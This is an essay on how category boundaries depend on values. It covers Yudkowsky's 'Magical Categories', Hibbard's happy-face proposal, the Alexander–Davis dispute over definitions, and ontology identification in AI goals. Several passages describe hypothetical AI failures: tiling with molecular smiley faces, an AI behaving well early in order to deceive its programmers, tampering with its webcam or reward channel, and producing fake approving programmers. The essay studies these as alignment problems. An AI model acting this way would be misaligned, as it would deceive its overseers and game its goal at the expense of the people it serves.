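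Yudkowsky begins with the example of poison. Nobody can tell by looking at hemlock, cyanide and carrots which of them are poisonous. People define a poison by what it does to a body, and even this definition needs qualifications, since a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head is also fatal. The category is still natural in Yudkowsky's sense, because people can test by experiment whether something belongs to it.

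He then imagines one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain, leaving just enough for the body to keep breathing in a hospital. Most people would call the brain poison fatal and the kidney poison merely dangerous. Both destroy an organ, and Yudkowsky thinks people separate them because they care much more about brains. In his terms, the boundary depends on their utility function, the ranking of outcomes that guides their choices. The example supports this less clearly than he suggests, because losing most of one's brain also changes one's future behaviour far more than losing a kidney does, so someone who cared only about prediction might draw the same boundary.

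A better example is the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. She died in 2005, after doctors removed it. A scan could show how much of her brain was left, and a test could show whether she could solve a mathematical problem, but people had to decide which of these facts mattered before they could say whether she was still a person. Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. He thinks "true happiness" is another example, because when people ask whether an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre would produce it, they are mostly asking whether that kind of pleasure is worth having.

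He introduced the term partly to expose people who settle a moral question by declaration, for example by insisting that Schiavo was a person simply because she had human DNA. He also wanted to explain why it is hard to give an AI a goal, even a silly one such as filling the universe with paperclips.

"Paperclip" is normally an easy category, because people want paperclips for holding paper together and can test a doubtful object by trying it. But suppose someone valued paperclips for their own sake and trained an AI with examples of paperclips, staples and glue sticks. The AI might later consider making paperclip shapes the size of molecules. Its owner would have decided, after some agonising, that these were not real paperclips, but never thought of them during training. The usual test would not settle the question, because this owner does not value paperclips for their use. The AI could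 be told to ask its owner, but then "ask", "owner" and "say yes" would need exact boundaries too.

A reader explained the difference well. Two people can mean slightly different things by a word and never notice, because nothing they encounter fits one meaning but not the other. The mismatch matters when one of them gives a machine the word as a goal, because a powerful machine can create things that fit only one of the meanings.

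### Machines trained on happy faces

Yudkowsky's other essay criticised a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for computer graphics researchers, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, arguing that laws are always ambiguous. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result permanently into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were not.

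Hibbard also warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, because the machine might then raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a model. The passage that Yudkowsky quoted in 2008 leaves this out.

The two men had been arguing since at least May 2003, when Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's machine. Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent mind would develop a model of the world in which happiness meant friends, freedom, food and a loving family. He compared such a mind to a baby, who first responds to warmth and milk and later comes to love its mother.

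In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's AI would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied by email that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that Yudkowsky should not assume it would fail at distinctions "trivial to current humans". In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called the scenario contradictory because the AI in it was clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

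Yudkowsky (2006) answered that Hibbard had confused discriminating with classifying. A machine can discriminate between two pictures just by detecting that they differ, which any computer can do by comparing the pixels, but to classify them it must decide whether the difference matters. A superintelligence would notice that a molecular smiley face was not a human face, but it might still count both as smiles.

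In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrates this with two small data sets. People label the objects in the first, the training set, and the AI encounters those in the second after it has become a superintelligence.

| Objects | Label in training | If "smile" means a human smile | If "smile" means anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles 1–3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat and a car | No | No | No |
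| Smile 4 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Molecular smiley faces 1 and 2 | None | No | Yes |
| More frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | None | No | No |

Both meanings fit every label the AI has seen. So do many others, since the 11 objects in the second set can be labeled in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways. The numbers are much larger for real pictures. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images and 2^(2^65536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Yudkowsky refers readers to the conceptspace essay for the reasoning. This reference is further evidence of the link between his work on words and his work on AI.

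### The tank story

Yudkowsky also tells a story that he says "might or might not be fact". The US Army wants a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of empty forest, and train the network on half of each. It then classifies all the remaining photographs correctly. But when the Pentagon tests it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. The photographs they kept back came from the same days, so they did not reveal the problem.

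In his 2006 email, Yudkowsky imagined the reverse case, in which someone wanted a weather detector, used the same photographs and labels, and was dismayed to get a tank detector. The network is wrong only relative to what its makers wanted, which the photographs do not show.

The story is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, traces printed versions back to 1992, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told it and called it a legend. In their version, the tanks were in sunshine and the empty woods were under cloud. In other versions, the photos differed in the time of day or in how the film was developed. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to find the source, considered a well-known set of military images but ruled it out because the story was already in print.

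In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described a likely origin of the story. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks, and suggested from the audience that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. The investigation connects his memory with work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose system for finding tanks in aerial photographs did well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The project also included research on a way to remove differences in overall brightness from images.

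Similar mistakes do happen. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and his colleagues photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and trained a program to tell them apart. It did surprisingly well. They then checked which parts of the pictures it was using and found that it relied on the bubbles in the alcohol, which differed from day to day, rather than the insects.

### Do the examples leave the boundary open?

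*Magical Categories* makes several claims that need separate support. The tennis calculation proves the claim that examples alone do not fix a boundary. But this is equally true of cats, chairs and tigers, which children learn from a handful of examples. The calculation shows that a learner needs an inductive bias, but not that a machine's bias will differ from a human's, because the number of concepts that fit the data does not determine how likely a particular learner is to choose each one.

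Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made a similar objection in the comments. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad goal, but argued that intelligence consists largely of forming deep and reliable abstractions. The network in the tank story had seen a few biased photographs, he said, whereas a superintelligence would learn from an enormous range of sources and form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness. He suspected that people could then open up its "brain", find these models and make them its goals.

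Yudkowsky replied that no single abstraction is the right one for a given thing. An apple can be classified as a red object, a product of evolution or something to sell, so a machine could have several good concepts and still use the wrong one. But three classifications are far fewer than the astronomical number he had started with, and a few well-chosen examples might be enough to pick the right one. If useful abstractions are rare, as Legg believed, the counting argument is much weaker. Neither man had much evidence in 2008 about what a very capable learner would do. Some critics now say that language models provide that evidence and that it refutes the essay.

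### Concepts more complicated than they seem

Yudkowsky next claims that people underestimate how complicated their own concepts are, especially concepts of things they value. Hibbard thought a molecular smiley face was obviously not a smile. Yudkowsky thinks this seemed obvious only because Hibbard was unconsciously consulting his own wishes for the AI. If Hibbard had been classifying works of art, he might have said that the Mona Lisa was smiling, even though the painting is only paint.

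Yudkowsky supports this with an argument that doesn't depend on counting. Suppose someone trains an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Doctors then could not keep a body alive after its brain was ruined, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to think about such a case. The considerations that later divided people over Schiavo did not affect the labels, so the AI cannot infer them from the labels, however intelligent it is.

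Hibbard (2006) had replied to the smiley-face example that people broadly agree about what is human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do, though he accepted that some cases would be ambiguous. This is a reasonable answer for smiley faces, which nearly everyone would reject, but not for Schiavo, about whom people disagreed bitterly. The smiley faces are therefore one of Yudkowsky's weakest examples, though they are his most memorable. A reader who accepted his general point called the example one of the stupidest he could have chosen, and suggested instead an AI that drugs the water supply to make everyone deeply content.

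Hibbard had also changed his proposal before the dispute over the book chapter. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) replaced the fixed way of recognising happiness with two learning processes that run together. One keeps relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded when those people are happy. The system would give most weight to long-term happiness and would count the dead as extremely unhappy, so that it gained nothing by letting unhappy people die. In a later email, Hibbard withdrew his 2001 idea of fixing in advance how the system recognises happiness, and asked Yudkowsky to criticise the new version.

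Yudkowsky (2006) saw no relevant difference between the two proposals, which is unfair to the later one. A system that keeps learning can take account of moral questions that nobody had thought of when its training began, which pictures from ancient Greece could not cover. But the later proposal relies on the people the system recognises to judge whether its idea of a person is right. If the system began to count mannequins as people, it would treat them as judges too. In 2008 Yudkowsky added that such an AI might mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

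A more modest remedy is for the AI to detect unfamiliar cases and ask about them. A later commenter on *Magical Categories* pointed out that some classifiers can already put an object in neither category. The tennis program could do this too. Its six remaining rules split evenly on a sunny, warm day with normal humidity, which is a good reason to ask. This approach doesn't require a perfect boundary, but the right rule must be among the program's candidates, and its objective must favor getting an honest answer over getting a yes.

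### A correct concept and a bad goal

Yudkowsky's last claim applies even if the AI makes no mistake about categories. Suppose Hibbard gave an AI exactly his own concept of a human smile. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well. Once it was powerful enough, Yudkowsky writes, it would tear off people's faces, fix them in a lasting smile and "start xeroxing". These would still be real human smiles by Hibbard's own standard. A commenter added that an AI that understood its position early on would have a reason to behave well just to deceive its programmers, since the few smiles it could earn honestly were trivial compared with what it could make later.

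This is a sound argument against maximising smiles, and better pattern recognition doesn't answer it. A superintelligence that values smiles will go on producing them even if, as Hibbard argued in his defence, it can tell smiles from happiness. But Hibbard wanted machines to value happiness and to use faces as evidence of it, so he could reply that Yudkowsky was attacking a cruder goal than his.

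In June 2006 another member of the mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, tested that reply by suggesting that a machine built to make people happy would find their pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which involves love, meaningful work and good conversation. He said the machine would share this judgement. Powell objected that he would not do this to people because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine cared only about their happiness.

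Six years later, Hibbard conceded something close to this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that an AI built to his design would change people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general problem to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, not to Yudkowsky, and still regarded the smiley-face argument as a mistake, though now a moot one. Even an AI that perfectly understood life satisfaction could change people in this way, because altering what satisfies them may be the easiest way to produce more satisfied people.

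## Can a category be wrong if it serves a purpose? The dispute of 2014 to 2021

If the boundaries of "poison" and "person" depend on what people value, perhaps people may draw any boundary that suits them. Readers suggested something like this in February 2008 in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008), six months before he wrote about categories that depend on values. Years later, two writers who had both built on his essays on words disagreed about this idea.

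### Dolphins and red flowers

Yudkowsky's essay begins with someone who decides, after pondering the word "art", that it means whatever people design to create a reaction in an audience. He replies that a word is a signal and has no hidden essence to discover, but that people can usefully work out which things resemble each other and which share a cause. He imagines someone who defines "electromugnetism" to cover lightning, compasses and Franz Mesmer's "animal magnetism", now called hypnosis, but not light. Anyone who then asked how electromugnetism works would have trouble, because the definition includes hypnosis, which is unrelated to lightning and compasses, and leaves out light, which is related to them.

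Yudkowsky judges lists in the same way. Someone who draws up a list is guessing that its members belong together for some reason, and may find, after learning the reason, that one of them doesn't belong. People once counted dolphins as fish, and a clever arguer could define "fish" as salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins and trout, then insist that a list cannot be wrong. Yudkowsky calls this a nitwit game. A commenter added that someone who groups dolphins with salmon and trout will probably expect dolphins to lay eggs.

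Other commenters thought Yudkowsky had overlooked the purposes words serve. One wanted a word for red flowers "because I like red flowers", and cared more about that than about how botanists classify them. Another suggested "fishoids" as a useful word for everything that swims with fins. A reader called Public Heretic argued that categories can be better or worse for making predictions but are never true or false, so a category that predicts nothing is unproductive rather than mistaken.

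Yudkowsky answered Public Heretic by pointing to *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, where he treats a new word as a promise that it will help people make inferences. He did not reply directly about the red flowers. By his rule, a word for red flowers is worth having if they share something else, such as the birds that pollinate them. The word also helps anyone who wants to predict which flowers Public Heretic will enjoy, just as "sparg" helped to predict what the vanadium collector would bring home. But the rule doesn't specify whose preferences justify a new word.

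Yudkowsky's dolphin example is also less simple than he made it seem. A later commenter pointed out that if dolphins are not fish because they have more in common with land animals than with trout, the same reasoning might exclude lungfish and coelacanths. Some biologists would abolish the category "fish" or keep it only for the ray-finned fishes, which make up 96 per cent of fish species. Ancestry alone therefore doesn't produce the everyday category, which includes lungfish and excludes dolphins. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, a philosopher's essay from the book *Folkbiology*, goes further and argues that whales were fish while people used the word that way, and stopped being fish when nearly all educated people became confident that they weren't.

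### King Solomon's whale

Scott Alexander made the best-known case for choosing categories by their purposes in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014). He starts with atheists who argue that the Bible is fallible because it calls the whale that swallowed Jonah a fish. He then imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that a whale is a *behemah*, like a cow, and not a *dag*, like a herring. Solomon answers that *dag* are finned creatures that swim in the sea. The traveller cites genes and the whale's tiny hairs, but Solomon only cares which ministry should manage whale oil. The Ministry of Dag suits the job because it is on the coast and has ships, while the Ministry of Behemah has hunters on horseback. Solomon could learn everything the traveller knows about whales and still have no reason to change how he uses *dag*.

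Alexander accepts that the facts are fixed, and that whales have hair whatever anyone calls them. But when an animal has some features of one group and some of another, people have to choose a tiebreaker, and biologists chose ancestry because they care about it. Astronomers voted publicly on a tiebreaker for Pluto.

Alexander compares categories to national borders. An official drawing a border between Israel and Palestine might connect Gaza to the West Bank, but this would cut off the Israeli city of Eilat. The official has to weigh such drawbacks, and there is no correct border. Splitting the land in half with a straight line would be foolish because it would serve almost nobody's aims, but it would not be false. Borders can also have odd exceptions for good reasons. Turkey held a tiny plot inside Syria because an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks was buried there. He thinks a category "fish"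 that contained herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be foolish in the same way as the straight line.

Alexander wrote the essay mainly to answer people who say that calling a transgender man a man puts kindness before truth. Typical men have Y chromosomes and male anatomy and think of themselves as men, but these features don't always occur together. People with androgen insensitivity syndrome can have Y chromosomes and female bodies, and Alexander expects that most people would call them women, even though most also seem to treat the Y chromosome as decisive. Transgender people and their supporters propose using self-identification to decide when the features conflict. Alexander argues that this proposal can be wise or unwise but not true or false, and he thinks it is wise. He had just admitted a suicidal transgender man to the psychiatric hospital where he worked, and he argues that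 people can adjust a category to save a life, just as a country can adjust its border to include a tomb.

This position is stronger than the claim that words are arbitrary. Alexander also approved of separate terms for chromosomes, anatomy and gender, so that people could be exact when they needed to be. When some readers took him to mean that anyone can define words freely, he added in a note that bad definitions cause confusion and help people deceive others, and that usually only a few definitions are plausible given how the world is. This puts him close to Yudkowsky, except that he still denies that a bad boundary is a factual error.

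### What a purpose can change

Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). He concedes more about dolphins than Yudkowsky had. Ancient sailors had good reason to want a word for salmon, sharks and dolphins together, because knowing that an animal lives in water lets people predict that it has fins and a streamlined body. But about 97 per cent of known fish species lay eggs, and dolphins don't. In other respects dolphins resemble monkeys, squirrels and horses. Dolphins belong to both clusters, each visible in a different set of features.

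Davis argues that people's purposes determine which features are worth predicting, and that the world then determines which groupings predict them well. For example, suppose four objects have two measurements each, x and y: A is (0, 0), B is (1, 10), C is (9, 1) and D is (10, 9). You learn only which group an object belongs to, and guess that it has the group's average value. A grouping's score is the sum of your squared errors, so lower is better.

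| Groups | Error when predicting x | Error when predicting y |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 82 | 82 |
| A and B; C and D | 1 | 82 |
| A and C; B and D | 81 | 1 |
| A; B, C and D | 48.7 | 48.7 |

To predict x, it is best to group A with B. Their average x is 0.5, so each guess is off by 0.5. The same is true of C and D, so the four squared errors add up to 1. To predict y, it is best to group A with C. The two purposes need different categories, and neither grouping is the only correct one, much as Solomon and the biologists can both be right about whales.

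Suppose someone who wants to predict x moves B into the group with C and D, leaving A on its own. The average x of the larger group is 6.67, and the error rises from 1 to about 48.7. However you weight x against y, one of the two even splits does better than this grouping. Someone who still wants A on its own must therefore want something other than good predictions of x and y.

Davis thinks Alexander's comparison of categories to borders obscures this difference. A political map can leave out mountains because its users don't need them. That is different from leaving Everest off a map of mountains because your sister died climbing it and seeing the name would make you sad. Similarly, someone might decline to call a pill poison because it is harmless to humans, or because the manufacturer might sue. In the first version of each case, the purpose determines what information the map or word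 should provide, while in the second, someone wants to avoid the effects of providing it.

His best example is set in Yudkowsky's factory. After years of sorting bleggs and rubes, you ask for a promotion, and the boss makes you Vice President of Sorting. Your work, your boss and your pay of $9.50 an hour stay the same. Suppose two thirds of jobs used to have low pay and a modest title, and the rest had high pay and a grand title. You could then infer the pay exactly from the title, and the mutual information between them was 0.918 bits. If employers give grand titles to half of the low-paid jobs, the mutual information falls to 0.252 bits. A few workers may benefit by impressing employers who haven't noticed the change, but everyone who used titles to judge jobs has lost information.

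The new title pleases you only while you associate it with better jobs, and giving it out as a courtesy weakens that association. This is a serious problem for Alexander's argument if people value a word for what it lets others infer, but less serious if they value the treatment that comes with the word, since the boss could have given every vice president a better office.

### Redefinition and deception

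Davis returned to the subject in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021). He uses "unnatural category" to mean one with an irregular boundary that predicts badly, whereas Yudkowsky had used the term for boundaries that depend on values. Davis explains that a category can depend on values and still predict well. Hemlock and cyanide would look like a strange pair to a chemist who had never seen a human, but they form a compact category for someone predicting human health. Yudkowsky's point about poison therefore fits Davis's rule, because caring about human health changes what people need to predict.

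Davis next asks why anyone would choose a boundary that predicts badly. In his example, a programmer builds a system that labels bleggs and rubes, and secretly owns part of the firm that supplies them. The factory pays $2 for each object labelled a blegg and $1 for each rube. Sensible categories reduce the average squared error in predicting an object's features from 13.63 to 1.38, while a distorted set that counts some rubes as bleggs reduces it only to 4.12. But if the score also rewards the supplier's income, the distorted set scores best, because it makes the factory overpay for those rubes.

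In another example, a seller delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver ones, but his receipt lists 60 gold and 20 silver. He might have lied about 20 bars. Or he might use "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers, in which case the receipt is true in his language. A buyer who knows the seller's habits will expect the same metal in either case. Davis concludes that changing a definition can have the same effect as lying. He thinks people can also fool themselves this way. Someone who redefines "funny" to include his own jokes may feel better, but is less likely to practise telling them.

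One reader objected that a definition announced in advance deceives nobody. Another said that listeners can cope much better with someone who uses "book" for books and vegan chocolate bars than with someone who uses it for books and a few unspecified other things. Davis replied that if openness makes a redefinition honest, then a liar whose rate of lying everyone knows is honest too. But his arithmetic omits a difference between the cases. Once the bars arrive, the buyer can check the serial numbers and hold the seller to his rule, whereas a seller who merely admits to lying a third of the time has given the buyer no rule to check. Davis has shown that a bad category can lose as much information as a lie, but that does not make every such category deceptive.

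A third reader imagined a device that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fireplace. If most people liked it as much as a real one, architects and their clients might call both "fireplaces", and the shared name would tell outsiders something true about what those people care about. The reader suggested that "trans women are women" could work similarly, as a statement that a community doesn't distinguish between trans and cis women in most situations. Davis didn't mind people arguing that the experience of a fire matters more than its heat, but he objected to calling the device a fireplace just so that the head of the company making it won't be sad. He said the company's head presumably wants to make something people want, which a new definition cannot achieve.

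The reader answered that this depends on the person. If the head of the company is happy for friends to buy the device out of sympathy, and everyone knows that is why they buy it, he gets what he wants from the label and nobody is deceived. The reader wondered whether this was the real disagreement between Davis and the other two, Alexander and Yudkowsky. Perhaps Alexander and Yudkowsky believed that transgender people would be happy with recognition given out of care, while Davis thought they wanted the word to be true of them in its old sense. Philosophy can't settle that, and transgender people may well differ on it.

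### Whales once more

Sea animals came up again in the dispute in 2021, when Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, claimed on social media that "fish" naturally means all swimming creatures, including dolphins. Davis quoted and disputed this in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021). Soares said in the discussion there that he had not been making a veiled point about gender, though he suspected Alexander's essay had influenced him.

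Davis answered the general question in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), which responds to the complaint that ancestry matters only to biologists. He argues that genes affect many features at once. Animals that share recent ancestors therefore tend to be alike in many ways, including ways nobody has checked, while animals that share a habitat are alike in fewer. He gives a similar reason why English has the short word "bird" for sparrows and penguins but not bats, although sparrows and bats both fly.

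A commenter asked Davis to suppose that whales now share 85 per cent of their features with land mammals and 15 per cent with fish. Would they still be mammals if, after another billion years in the sea, they shared 99 per cent with fish? Davis replied that he wanted categories that give useful information and had never meant that ancestry should always decide. Another commenter calculated that, at 85 per cent, someone who treats whales as mammals will be right about an unknown feature 5.67 times as often as someone who treats them as fish. This assumes that every feature matters equally. Solomon had asked only whether to hunt the animal from a ship or a horse, and *dag* was the better category for answering that.

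### Comfort, coordination and courtesy

By this point Davis and Alexander both accepted that whales have hair, that more than one grouping of animals can be useful, and that facts about the world make some groupings much worse than others. They disagreed about which purposes may count in favour of a category.

Coordination is the easiest to accept. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it too. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, though people mature gradually. A court that assessed each person's maturity would be more accurate, but people could not predict its rulings, whereas everyone can check a date of birth. Alexander defended the biologists' use of ancestry partly on these grounds. Davis also accepted that people may define a word by something easy to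 agree on, even though this makes it somewhat less accurate.

A category that begins as a convention can later support predictions. Once the law treats eighteen-year-olds as adults, "adult" predicts who can vote and sign contracts. If a community addresses people by the gender they declare, "man" and "woman" predict how its members treat one another. One of Davis's critics argued that most people have little use for knowing someone else's chromosomes, unless they are that person's doctor or hope to have children with them. Davis thought this ignored how many other traits depend on sex. Evidence could help resolve this part of their disagreement, because it concerns what people need to predict in daily life.

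Comfort and courtesy are harder cases because they can favour a category that predicts worse. In the example with four points, suppose people want to predict x, but B suffers from being grouped with A. Moving B adds 47.7 to the error. If sparing B is worth more than that, moving B gives the better result overall. Alexander would include B's suffering in the calculation, and Davis doesn't deny that it could justify the move. Davis wrote that he could not prove that counting plant-based substitutes as "meat" was the wrong decision if it would spare animals from factory farms. But he insists that the total error is still 48.7, however much good the new grouping does, and that people should admit they are accepting that error for another benefit.

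Davis is right that B's comfort doesn't help anyone predict x, but that doesn't make prediction the only standard for a word. People also use words such as "torture" to assign duties and blame, and a definition can do that well or badly. Alexander needs to account for the fact that redrawing a category can make predictions worse. His comparison with national borders obscures this problem, because hardly anyone uses a border to guess the unseen features of what lies inside it.

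Less is lost when people have two words. Those who need to predict x can keep a name for the group containing A and B, while everyone else uses the grouping that spares B. Alexander's separate terms for chromosomes, anatomy and gender would do this. The two sides could then agree on every prediction and still argue, as in a metalinguistic negotiation, over which group should keep the short, familiar word. Davis's calculations give a reason not to change that word's meaning without warning, because listeners will go on drawing the old inferences for a while. That reason disappears once everyone has learned the new meaning, and people then have to decide whether the change is worth the longer phrases some speakers will need.

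## Goals stated in a world-model that changes: ontology identification from 2011

Davis and Alexander disagreed about how to sort things whose features they could both list. From 2011, alignment researchers studied a harder case, in which a mind discovers that its list of what exists was wrong. Suppose programmers build an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them, so the AI's first model of the world treats atoms as basic objects. Later the AI finds that a model of protons, neutrons and electrons predicts its observations better, and later still it switches to quantum fields. Neither new model has carbon atoms as basic objects, so it is unclear what the AI's goal now refers to.

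Anyone who knows some chemistry would say that a carbon atom has turned out to be a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and that the AI should carry on. But a program needs a rule to reach that answer. Researchers call the set of things and properties that make up an agent's model of the world its "ontology". Ontology identification is the problem of finding what corresponds, inside an AI's own model, to the things a human goal mentions. Unlike the owner in the 2008 paperclip example, who had never decided where the boundary lay, the programmers here drew an exact boundary, but in a model that the AI has since given up.

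### De Blanc's corridor

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a 2011 paper for the Singularity Institute, Peter de Blanc called this situation an ontological crisis and proposed a way to resolve it.

De Blanc first considered stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensors, an easier solution because these stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way and tries to maximise the numbers arriving through a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because builders want an agent to change the world, and AIXI might tamper with the channel instead. For example, an AI whose only goal was to see diamonds through its webcam could put a photograph of them in front of the lens.

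De Blanc's own method keeps the old goal and translates the new model back into the old one. The goal is a utility function U, which gives a number to every state of the old model, O₀. A map φ takes each state s of the new model, O₁, and assigns probabilities to the old states t that it might correspond to. The agent can then value the new state by averaging:

value of s = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

For the diamond-making AI, φ would turn an arrangement of protons, neutrons and electrons into an arrangement of atoms, and the AI would count the diamonds in the second arrangement.

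The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc considered only models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent observes something that depends on the resulting state. He added a second map, from the old model to the new, and wrote it φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly undo φ. With a good pair of maps, you could translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict there what an action will do, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same would work with the two models swapped.

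Let Tˣ be the table of probabilities for how action x changes the state, and let A be the table that links states to observations. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly Q approximates P. The best maps make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first two terms compare predictions about states, and the last two compare predictions about observations.

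De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end and thinks the corridor has four locations, but then learns that there are five. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. The second column below gives the best result of ten runs. The last column gives the values his map assigns to a goal he did not consider.

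| New location | Matching old location | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect, and this case is easy because the agent can see when it is there. Old location 3 is harder. In the four-location corridor it was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, but in the longer corridor these are different places. The map matches it to the place next to the right end because the old and new locations behave most alike there. If the programmer cared about the distance from the left end, the agent will stand in the wrong place, and neither model contains the information it would need to detect the error.

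De Blanc called his method ad hoc and wrote that he wanted to start work on the subject rather than settle it. The calculation is impractical for large models, and the method assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change. The paper cites only Hutter and not the essays on words, although it came from the institute where Yudkowsky worked. The paper and the essays share the idea that a good correspondence preserves predictions.

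### People in the same position

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, applied de Blanc's idea to people. He imagined a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, sofas and pets, and its goal is a function of these. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics. The goal function takes a list of household objects as input but now receives a list of particles, so the robot crashes.

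Dai thought human goals were in much the same state. People divide the world into themselves, other people and dumb matter, and treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person, but physics has no such labels. People mostly avoid the crisis by keeping their everyday model and consulting physics only when they need it, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Dai doubted this would keep working if people could make many copies of themselves or merge their minds. He also thought it possible that there is no principled way to translate human goals into the terms of physics, in which case nihilism might be a reasonable response.

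LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives the loss of religious faith as a clear example of such a crisis in a person. Dai disagreed, arguing that someone who stops believing in God removes one item from their model and keeps the rest. One commenter wrote that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. When another asked for a real moral problem of this kind, someone suggested the question of when a fetus begins to feel pain.

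A more technical reply was that human values already apply to the physical world. The world causes a person's mental picture, and the person judges that picture, so combining the two steps gives a judgement of the world itself. This has the same form as applying de Blanc's φ and then U. But the first step includes every mistake the person makes in perceiving the world, so a fake diamond that looks real counts as a diamond. Researchers later met this problem again when they tried to train AI systems on human answers. Dai cited de Blanc but named none of the essays on words in his post.

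### The diamond problem

The diamond example comes from Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015), where he asked for a formula for an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had a physically impossible amount of computing power. He chose diamond because, unlike happiness, it has a crisp definition, so he could set aside the difficulty of describing human values.

LessWrong's *ontology identification*, a page written for the explanatory website Arbital, discusses some attempts to define a goal about diamonds in terms of an AI's world-model. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations, such as pictures from a webcam. A program that predicts those pictures well may contain a detailed model of the world, but nobody has a general rule for finding the diamonds in an arbitrary program.

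Yudkowsky then restricts the agent to models made of classical atoms. He supposes, unrealistically, that the model stores each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The goal can then be defined by counting the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. But the real world isn't made of classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer built from classical atoms is simulating quantum physics, and that it is seeing the output. It will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer.

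In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares described a related failure in an AI that learns its goal from examples. MIRI announced the paper in *New report* (2015) as the last of six on its research agenda. In his example, programmers label possible outcomes by how much diamond they contain and write a tool that finds the atoms in the AI's model. When the AI adopts a new model based on nuclear physics, the tool finds no carbon, so every outcome scores the same.

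The result would be stranger than a crash. Suppose the AI is 99.9999 per cent sure of nuclear physics and gives one chance in a million to a world of basic atoms. One plan would turn a mountain of coal into diamond if nuclear physics is true and would achieve nothing otherwise. A second plan would make a single diamond, but only in the world of basic atoms. The values of the two plans are:

coal plan = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0

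other plan = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001

The AI prefers the second plan even though it is almost certain the plan will do nothing, because its behaviour depends entirely on a possibility it considers very unlikely.

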